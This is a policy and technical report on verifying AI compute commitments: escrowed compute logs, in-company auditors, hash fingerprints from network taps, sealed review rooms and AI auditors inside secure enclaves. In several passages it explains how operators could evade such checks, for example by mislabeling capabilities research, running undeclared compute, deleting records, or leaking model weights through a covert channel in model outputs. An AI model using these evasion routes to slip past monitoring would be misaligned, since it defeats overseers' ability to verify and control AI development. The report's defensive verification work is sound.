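# Third-party escrow of raw compute logs and the conditions for release

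## What raw compute logs contain and what escrow would add

Raw compute logs record in detail each job that AI chips run, including who started it, what kind of chip it ran on, how long it took, and which code and data it used. Under third-party escrow, the owner of the chips would give these records, or the key needed to read them, to an outside custodian, who would release particular records only after an event that all sides had agreed on beforehand. Escrow addresses a practical difficulty in checking whether a company or state has kept a promise to limit what it does with its chips, for instance by using them less to build more capable models. Much of the evidence is in its own logs, which also contain its trade secrets and its customers' data.

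The operator is the company or state whose chips produce the logs. The verifier is whoever wants to check the operator's claims, such as a regulator, a rival company or a foreign government.

Data centres have long kept less detailed records, partly for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) surveys what companies that rent out AI chips collect. These providers record the customer's name, the hardware ordered and the hours of use, and the last two are hard for a customer to falsify. They also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep the machines running properly, and some record how heavily each chip is used. They do not normally keep the customer's code, data or training settings, and they design their services so that they cannot see them. A provider can use these records to estimate how much computing a customer did, and probably to tell whether a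 large job trained a model or served users, but not to identify the data that went into it.

Heim and colleagues proposed making these providers the record keepers of AI regulation. Their paper dates from the time of a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the proposal, regulators could ask for summary figures, while the detailed records would stay confidential unless an enforcement case or a court needed them, which is something like a release condition. But the records would have no neutral holder, because the company keeping them also sells chip time to the developer, and sometimes is the developer.

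### One row of a log

A company that runs its own jobs can log much more than one that rents its chips to others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company build a database with an entry for each workload, so that an outside auditor could check how the company divides its chips' time. In the first of the paper's invented example entries, a research job, a user called mchen ran a script called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9, using GB200 chips (a recent Nvidia product) for 96,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so the job could have occupied 4,000 chips for a day or 1,000 chips for four days.

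| Field | Entry | What a verifier could learn | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload type | R&D | Whether the job might count towards a limit on research | How the company splits its chips between research and customers |
| User | mchen | Whom to interview about the job | Who runs the large training jobs, and so whom to recruit |
| Chip type | GB200 | How to convert the hours into a common unit | What hardware the company has |
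| GPU-hours | 96,000 | How much of the company's capacity the job took | What its experiments cost |
| Time window | Start and end | Whether the job fell in a period of promised restraint | The pace of development, and perhaps the next launch date |
| Code and data | train.py, web-mix-v9 | Whether the job was the kind of work declared | The training method and the data recipe |

Most of the log's value and danger lies in its last line. A file called train.py could contain anything, so the name alone proves little. To learn whether the job improved the company's models, a verifier has to read the script and look at the dataset, which are exactly what a competitor would pay for. Dean and Larsen do not ask for a model name on research jobs, presumably because an experiment may not yet have produced a model worth naming, so verifiers would have to rely even more on the code and data for those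 jobs.

Research entries also link to any AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started, so a verifier could trace a chain of work that no employee launched by hand. Entries for customer use are sensitive in a different way because they hold the customer's account key, the model, the amount of text processed and the transcript, unless the company has agreed by contract to keep no data.

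### Why totals are not enough

An aggregate report reduces millions of such rows to a few shares. Dean and Larsen's example gives 64 percent of computing to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to screening for misuse, 4 percent to other research and 7 percent to idle chips, with a further 2 percent for customer traffic that the company later trains on. Nobody could steal a training method from those numbers or check whether they are right. Somebody at the company decided which research counted as making models more capable, a category that Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define crisply. If mchen's job were put in the wrong category, readers could not tell from the published percentages.

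An honestly reported total would be enough to check a rule that sets a percentage, but other rules need more detailed evidence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper on agreements between rival states, Cankaya considers rules such as allowing only approved models into use or banning certain uses of any model. The share of computing that goes to training reveals almost nothing about whether an operator obeys such rules, and Cankaya concludes that the evidence must cover individual workloads. As an intermediate option, Dean and Larsen would have companies publish, alongside the percentages, short descriptions of about 30 research projects drawn at random from those classed as harmless.

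A check on the hardware cannot replace the log either. Many recent server chips support attestation, in which the machine produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded at startup. A remote party can trace the signature back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. For an Nvidia chip, the attestation report identifies the firmware and the driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). But the same firmware and driver can run either a forbidden training job or a customer's chatbot, and new data can arrive long after startup. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Nvidia, describes existing GPU attestation as a load-time check without guarantees about the run itself. Attestation can still support a log, since a verifier could use it to confirm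 that the machine started with the agreed logging program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that security features in the chips could ensure that the chips log traces of their own activity.

### What escrow adds to a duty to keep records

In escrow, one party deposits material with a custodian, who releases it to another party only if agreed conditions are met. SCL's *Software Escrow* describes an arrangement in which a software vendor, an escrow agent and a customer sign one agreement that names those conditions. With compute logs, the operator would deposit its records daily or weekly, the custodian would keep them, and the verifier could see named records after a release condition was met. One such condition might be an auditor's finding that the totals do not add up.

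If operators are only required to keep records, the records stay with the party under suspicion. An operator who has broken a rule has good reason to delete the incriminating row, and a regulator who asks for it a year later may never learn that it existed. If a copy is deposited with a third party on the day the record is made, it survives even if the operator deletes the original. Escrow also protects the operator's confidential information. A verifier with a general right of inspection could read mchen's script out of curiosity or on behalf of a domestic competitor. Under escrow, the verifier sees only the records named in the agreement, and only after the event it specifies. Whether rival states reach an agreement at all may depend on this protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the sensitivity of such information, in some possible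 futures, to that of the location of nuclear weapons.

Escrow creates one more place from which a thief or a spy could take the logs. Several tools reduce how much the custodian and the verifier need to see.

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a record. The operator makes it with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest edit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. The operator can therefore hand over the fingerprint of mchen's row today and keep the row. If a release condition occurs next year, the operator produces the row, and the verifier hashes it and checks the result against the fingerprint. Short, predictable records can be guessed, because someone who suspects that an entry reads either GB200 or H100 can hash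 both and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

Fingerprints also let a verifier check a small random sample instead of every record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of finding at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records the operator misreports and *k* is the number the verifier opens at random. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, however many records there are. In the paper's design, the records are pieces of network traffic, so a large hidden job should leave many false ones. In a database like Dean and Larsen's, however, a single row can stand for a whole training run. If one row in a million is false, 3,200 random checks would miss it more than 99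 percent of the time, so the verifier would do better to draw rows with probability proportional to their GPU-hours.

But a fingerprint does not preserve the underlying data. If the operator deletes a row, the verifier can prove that the row existed but cannot read it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the operator stores the data for as long as the agreement requires. Any such agreement would have to treat failure to produce a record as a breach in itself.

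If the custodian holds the full logs, the operator can encrypt them first and split the key. It might divide the key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it but two shares alone are useless. Then no single holder can open the logs if bribed or block their release by refusing to cooperate.

A sealed review limits what information gets out once the logs are opened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which a data centre trusted by both sides re-runs a declared job from its logged details and reports only whether the result matches. Reviewers could also use the same data to answer other questions, such as what model design the job used, and take away only the answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a jointly verified data centre of this kind in a scheme it describes as possible within a few years,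 given serious effort.

### Records that were false or missing from the start

A custodian can show that a record has not changed since it was deposited, but this does not show that the record was true at the time. If the operator deposits mchen's job falsely labeled as customer service, the fingerprint will still match. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes two ways an operator can cheat, by misleading auditors about the computing they can see or by doing the forbidden work on computing they cannot see. Baker and colleagues similarly divide the verification problem into declared and undeclared uses.

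An escrow scheme therefore needs a deposit check to test that the material is complete, readable and genuine. Re-running a sample of jobs can expose false rows. For missing rows, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the logged workloads must add up to the data centre's total capacity. For example, 10,000 identical chips supply 3.36 million GPU-hours over two weeks. If the operator left mchen's row out of the deposit, 2.9 percent of that total would be unaccounted for. The operator could try to pass the gap off as idle time, since idle chips account for 7 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, more than twice the size of the gap.

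So somebody has to measure whether supposedly idle chips are idle, preferably without relying on the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensing coil to record the electric current flowing to a GPU during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. Run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, ten thousand chips with a monitor each would produce over a thousand false alarms an hour, so investigators would need a way to sort them.

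The more serious weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making this recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Like deposited logs, the sensor therefore depends on the operator's honesty, in this case during the first recording. Undeclared data centres also send no logs. To find them, Baker and colleagues look partly to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

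### How far such escrow exists

Anyone setting up an escrow for compute logs or other records has to decide who holds them, what conditions trigger their release, and who checks the holder. The third question is easy to forget, but a custodian can lose the records, leak them, favor one party, or never test whether the files open.

As of December 2026, no escrow of raw compute logs is publicly known to be operating, though a developer and an auditor could have a private contract for one. The closest proposals don't give a third party custody of the logs. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company keeps the database and an auditor verifies what the company publishes from it. In Cankaya's working paper, the operator keeps the readable records, the verifier receives only fingerprints, and random samples go into a sealed review.

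Codekeeper already sells a service called *AI escrow*, in which an AI provider, its users and Codekeeper sign a single agreement. The provider's models, prompts and workflows go into a vault every day, Codekeeper checks the deposit every month, and the users receive it if the provider becomes insolvent, stops support or commits a material breach. Compute-log escrow would need the same legal form, including the regular check on the deposit. But Codekeeper's service is meant to keep a customer's business running after a supplier fails, and the deposit contains the software, with no record of what anyone's chips computed.

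## A company database read by an outside auditor

The simplest way to check a company's logs is to have an outsider read them where they are kept. Lifland proposed this in early November 2026 under the name verified compute allocation disclosures, and Dean and Larsen worked out the steps a week later. Each company would regularly report how it divides its chips' time, and an independent auditor would check the report. The disclosures are meant to support "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the point at which AI systems reach a given level of ability. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and they will be more willing to slow down too if they can see that it has.

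Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off depends on records like these, including rules that never mention computing. Suppose a company has to wait some months before its own staff may use a new model. The auditor then has to confirm that no job inside the company runs that model, which requires someone to check the model named in individual entries. The auditor also has to know that no hidden chips are running. Lifland would like the public to see the shares but regards only the records and the audit as essential.

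### From job entries to published shares

The database covers all the computing a company uses and sorts it into research, serving customers, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring for misuse. An auditor can check some entries against others; for example, each monitoring job is linked to the jobs it watches. In Dean and Larsen's invented table, one customer job and one monitoring job both cover 41 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes). If the company claimed to have screened far more text than its models had handled, the auditor could spot the mismatch.

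The hours need a common unit before they can be added. A GB200 does much more work in an hour than an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and the company in the example also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a single measure, such as H100-equivalents, and have the company publish its conversion ratios, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose a company spends 100 hours of new chips on research and 100 hours of old chips on customers. Research takes 75 percent of its computing if it counts one new chip as three old ones, but 67 percent if it counts one new chip as two.

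Next the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate research that makes models more capable from research that does not. A job goes in the first group if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes the model safer. This group includes experiments on algorithms and data, training better models, making and filtering training data, and any use of the company's own models to help with these.

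Another invented entry shows why this is difficult. The user rlopez ran a script named evals.py on a dataset named rl-envs-v2. The script's name suggests a test of a finished model, but the dataset's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which companies train models. The job could be a test, a training run, or a test whose results will guide the next round of training. To find out, somebody has to read the code and perhaps ask rlopez.

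Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will track the true effect of every job. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they worry little about activities that use hardly any compute. They reject the very robust definition of counting everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety and because they see a benefit in giving the public access to models. If reviewers found their definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping its exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that both would count towards the limit.

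Publishing safety research could avoid much of the sorting. *How to pace the US frontier*, released in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, whose blog later carried both November proposals, suggests that companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would then pay for the computing and give the results to its competitors. However, companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful.

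Idle chips produce no job entries, so the company has to estimate their share separately. This share includes spare machines kept for breakdowns, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. The company can then publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen compare the example shares given earlier, for a company running at full speed, with those of a company that has moved most of its computing away from capabilities research.

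| Use of computing | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds back into training counts as capabilities work, so the total to watch falls from 66 to 20 percent.

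Along with the shares, the company would publish its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. In each report, it would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" row, drawn in proportion to the computing they used. If the draws are independent, a mislabeled project that uses 10 percent of that row's computing has a 96 percent chance of appearing in a given report. One that uses 1 percent has a 26 percent chance, but if it ran all year it would almost certainly appear in at least one of 26 reports. Readers would still see only the company's own description of each project. Research filed under customer traffic would never appear in the sample, which is drawn only from the "other research" row, or 4 percent of the computing in the full-speed example.

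Dean and Larsen want companies to publish in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect liability to provide some of the assurance that an auditor would, since a chief executive who must vouch for the figures will want to be sure they are right.

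### What the auditor would read

For the last step, the audit, AI Futures Project proposed in August that auditors have extensive access inside the company, "acting like privileged internal employees". They would check that computing reported as customer service really served customers, and that the company was not training on data from those customers or on AI-generated data bought elsewhere. For the published safety research, they would have full access to the original job records and would rule on requests to keep parts of the code secret. The group thought interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties, but preferred to have auditors as well.

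Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal in an essay of 12 September 2026. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that at Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams. If disclosures came out every two weeks, these auditors would probably work at the company more or less permanently and read raw entries on its own systems. They could open mchen's train.py, ask mchen what the job was for, and compare the job's hours with the cloud provider's bill if the company had rented the chips.

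Some material may be too sensitive to show the whole audit team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, lists compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should receive. To protect secrets, it suggests letting only part of the audit team see certain documents, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarize or analyze material that the company cannot share directly. Using an AI system would suit millions of log entries, but the auditor would have to trust its summary and so would need some control over the system.

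### An error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to get around the limit. The loopholes that worry them most are computing outside the company's own systems and capabilities research filed under another heading. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because staff who have to meet a target can resolve one doubtful case after another in their employer's favor. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also warn of internal conspiracies that the leadership does not know about.

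Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure of this kind. This figure is estimated from argument, not measured, and it assumes that companies accept those measures. It can hold only if auditors can also put a limit on undeclared computing, because a hidden data centre changes the true shares without changing the logged ones. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

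An audit accurate to within 6 percent could confirm a large slowdown but would have trouble policing a tight limit. Suppose the 6 percent is a share of all the company's computing. A company that reported a fall in capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent might really be at 26, which would still be a clear slowdown. But Dean and Larsen also discuss a cap of 15 percent, which they roughly estimate would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. A company that reported 15 percent could be using 21, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The August plan would be harder still to enforce. AI Futures Project's example minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research leave 5 percent for capabilities work, and an error of 6 points would more than double that.

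### The auditor compared with a custodian

An auditor inside the company can make sense of the log in ways that a custodian holding only the files may not. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as little help as none. An auditor inside the company can also ask about an odd entry in the week it appears. If an escrowed log is released two years later, mchen may have left the company and nobody may remember what web-mix-v9 contained.

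The company also avoids the extra copy of the logs that escrow would create, and it can start with the people and machines it already has. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify, today or in the near future, how computing is divided between training and inference. It adds that human-led audits require some access and trust.

The main weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on trust. The operator holds the only copy of the log, as it would under any simple duty to keep records, so a regulator who doubts the auditor's conclusion has no independent record to check. Under escrow, a second reader could examine the same entries and reach a different conclusion.

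The operator will probably also pay the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They would impose waiting periods on people who move between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for a body to oversee the auditors and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. None of this would stop auditors from growing fond of the people they work beside. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

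Limits on what the auditor can publish are a further difficulty. Amodei would let evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though it could not redact a finding merely for being unfavorable. For compute logs, this right to redact would usually cover the code and the dataset that prove a job was misfiled, so an auditor might be able to report that a job was in the wrong category but not show why.

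Letting the auditor keep a copy of the log would solve some of these problems, and a new auditor could recheck the old one's work. But the auditor would then take on the burdens of a custodian. A firm that audited several AI companies would hold the training methods of direct competitors, and probably customers' conversations as well, which would attract spies and court orders.

Unlike a separate custodian, the auditor would also have a reason to withhold the log if it showed something the auditor had missed in last year's audit. An agreement could address this conflict of interest by letting someone else, such as a regulator or an arbitrator, decide when a release condition has occurred. It would also have to require the auditor to hand over the copy when the contract ends, or the operator could remove the outside record by changing auditors.

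### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the whole organization. The levels apply to safety and security claims in general, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what each would require for compute shares.

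| Level | What the auditor can offer | Evidence it would probably need for compute shares |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers | The totals, the method behind them and staff who can explain both |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, recommended soon for the leading developers | Raw entries, at least for a sample that the auditor chooses |
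| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider view of the company, not yet feasible | The full log and independent figures for the number of chips and their use |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters, not yet feasible | The full log and strong evidence that no entries are false or missing and no chips are hidden |

An auditor would therefore start to need raw logs at about the second level. At the first level, the auditor could check the arithmetic and ask whether the categories make sense, but would have to take the company's word for what mchen's job was.

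The levels also give some reason to doubt the 6 percent estimate. An audit that held the error to 6 percent against a company trying to cheat would nearly rule out serious deception about compute shares. Brundage and colleagues reserve that kind of assurance for the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged both upper levels technically and organizationally out of reach. Dean and Larsen could reply that computing is easier to count than most of what a safety audit covers, since chips are physical objects with a known capacity. That is a good answer for total compute, but it helps much less with classification, because a company can report every hour correctly and still give a misleading account of what the hours were for.

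Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Findings about compute shares would need to expire especially quickly, because a company can move thousands of chips from serving customers to research overnight. A verified report on the first half of March would not show how the company divided its compute in the second half.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

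According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. The accord at first had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

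*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it carries no penalties for missing a date.

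None of the five commitments gives the auditors access to compute records. Their stated subject is model safety, which an auditor can examine to some extent by testing the models and reading the company's own test results. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with an auditor who never opens the database. But each company will have to agree terms with its auditor anyway, and could include access to the database in them. For rented chips, the auditor would also want the cloud provider's records, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest providers, are not among the six signatories.

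## Logs that stay on site, with the key or the fingerprints held elsewhere

A company can let an auditor read its job records on its own premises. Few states would let a rival's inspectors do that, and few would send the records to a custodian abroad. Other designs keep the records on the operator's site and give outsiders only the fingerprints or the key. This is the strongest alternative to having a custodian store the logs, because someone who steals from the outsider gets no readable logs.

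### Fingerprints taken from the cables

In Cankaya's working paper, the verifier's equipment, rather than the operator's, makes the fingerprints. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world, where they copy and hash everything that passes.

1. The request comes in over a tapped cable and the answer goes out the same way, mixed with other traffic. The tap hashes the stream in slices, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins.
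2. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the operator an identical copy, and the operator recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the readable traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which slices belong to which request, answer or file.
4. At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random. The operator must then bring the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
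5. Computers in the room compare the traffic with the hashes and the manifest, run the model again to see whether it gives the same answer, and check the job against the agreed rules.
6. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree on it. If they find nothing wrong, it can consist of just the hashes they checked.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The room holds at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope. Cankaya avoids jointly trusted electronics because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build them and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Those researchers did build systems that work like the sealed room, such as CIVET,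 which analyzes radiation from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result.

The manifest is the closest thing in this design to a compute log, since it contains the operator's claims about what the servers did. The verifier can test those claims against the traffic, which a custodian with only the operator's files could not do. The verifier can also re-examine old hashes with better software, so anyone cheating would have to guess what future tools might detect.

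The operator's main burden is storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed would produce 1,260 petabytes of readable traffic in a year, assuming 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and about 200 bytes for each token with its packaging. The hard drives for one copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, and compression and better packaging could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

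Fingerprints of traffic show what crossed the cables but not everything the chips did in between. A hidden job could still run, although the operator would struggle to get the results out. The operator could hide them in ordinary answers, because a model's output can vary slightly from run to run and the choice between variants can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could still carry about 0.1 bits per token after the verifier's checks. At that rate, 200,000 busy GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. To close the channel, the operator could log everything needed to reproduce each answer exactly, including how many requests the chips were handling at once.

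### Why even encrypted copies stay inside

Under Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored building, not even in encrypted form. The paper assumes that the verifier may be a hostile state with the world's best hacking abilities, working with all its companies to steal the operator's models, code and training data. Monitoring should not make this theft any easier.

An encrypted log held by a custodian would not meet that standard. Once a copy is outside, the operator cannot recall it or know who else has copied it. A spy who cannot read it today can keep it until somebody steals the key or finds a flaw in the encryption. How much this matters depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. A training method may be out of date in two years, but customers' conversations and military uses could stay sensitive for decades.

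Outsiders can guess short records from their fingerprints, so each fingerprint that leaves the site has to cover enough text to make guessing impractical. A single token would be easy to guess, since a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip as fast as a bitcoin-mining chip could make 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or making one fingerprint for every hundred or so network packets.

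If everything stays on site, every monitored data centre needs its own sealed room, and each room is another place secrets could leak from. The verifier's computers in the room handle model weights and customer data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could deliberately make its computer's output disagree, and the missing verdict would convey one bit. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. However, the room might hold only three racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data centre.

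Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become fast enough. These let an operator prove a statement about a record without showing the record to anyone. They are still slow. With a system called zkLLM, one older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The processing itself normally takes about a second or less.

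### If the operator destroys or withholds a record

Under Cankaya's rules, an operator fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce a record or produces one that does not match its hash. If the computers cannot reproduce the recorded answer, or their results differ from each other, an investigation follows, because faulty equipment could be the cause.

The rule deters deletion only if the penalty for losing a record is at least as severe as the penalty for what the record would have shown. Suppose an agreement suspends a company for a forbidden training run but only fines it for a missing file. If mchen's job was such a run, the company would do best to delete the file and pay the fine. Even a harsh penalty would not help the verifier learn how capable the resulting model is or where it has gone, whereas a custodian's copy of the file might. Nuclear inspectors took a similar risk when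 Iran kept the recordings from cameras at its own sites.

The design assumes an operator that wants to keep looking honest. Such an operator has to escape detection every time it cheats, because being caught once is enough to expose it. A state that has decided to leave the agreement no longer needs to avoid detection and can wipe everything as it leaves.

Honest operators lose files too. Cankaya points out that a failed match doesn't show whether a cheat or a cosmic ray caused it. If the verifier accepts every excuse, cheats will use them, but if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The paper calls for tests to learn how often innocent faults occur, and for a procedure that gradually widens disclosure until it reaches a finding of error or malice. It leaves the details of the investigation to political negotiation. Requiring two copies in different parts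 of the site would partly help, because a broken disk would no longer be much of an excuse for a missing file. In the example above, the second copy would cost another €22.5 million.

### Fingerprints of a training run

Taps work best on customer traffic, where a request goes in and an answer comes out. A training run can last for weeks inside a cluster and send little across its boundary. To cover training, Cankaya would either put the whole cluster behind the taps or tap its much faster internal networks, probably recording only random samples. Engineers are still studying whether internal taps are practical.

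*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic arrangement three years earlier, for training runs. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses the chip's work and hashes the part of the model in its memory. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

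The verifier then chooses parts of the transcript to check. The operator loads them into a cluster that both sides trust, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with what the chip recorded. The operator must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use, so it cannot tailor a false transcript to pass them.

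Larger runs require far fewer inspections to detect. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100 chips and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year. For a run about 30 times larger, 771 would be enough. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of the larger size among ten million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

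The weak point is the transcript, because an operator might be able to construct a false one that leads to the same hash. Researchers had already defeated some of the methods for detecting this, and Shavit left a provably secure method to future work. Shavit would treat an operator's refusal to take part in the checks as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### A sealed room on neutral ground

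The trusted cluster could also be housed away from the operator's site. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and monitor, preferably in a country closely aligned with neither. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The operator would have to send confidential samples there, which Cankaya wants to avoid, but would have a veto over what happened to them afterwards.

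Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers in the building without the other's consent, in case somebody attacked it. The building would hold only the samples under review, while the operator kept the original logs and the verifier kept the fingerprints, so the two sides could repeat the review elsewhere if the operator still cooperated. If the building held the only copy of the logs, a guilty operator could use this right to destroy the evidence.

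Human reviewers could handle questions that software cannot settle. They would see only agreed parts of the data and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. However, reviewers would remember what they saw. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. It also considers making them live in isolation, but regards this as unworkable in most cases.

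### An AI auditor that holds the key

A company and a regulator in the same country may be able to use a simpler tool, a trusted execution environment. This is a walled-off part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it started. In a 2026 design for an "auditor in a box", the program runs an openly available AI model that reads confidential data and answers questions about it.

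The program creates a public key and a matching private key inside the environment. Anyone can encrypt a record with the public key, but the private key that decrypts it never leaves the environment in readable form. The company encrypts its logs as it generates them and stores only the encrypted version. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the permitted questions, the model's instructions and the form of the answers, and the environment rejects anything outside the plan. A short conventional program can limit the output to one bit, yes or no, so that even a malfunctioning model cannot release more than that in one run.

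The designers intended the box for customers' conversations, so that a customer could let an AI company check them for, say, bioweapons research and be sure that it was not also checking for political opinions. For compute logs, the box could read mchen's train.py and web-mix-v9 and report only whether the company had put the job in the right category. The plan would also have to limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility in a million.

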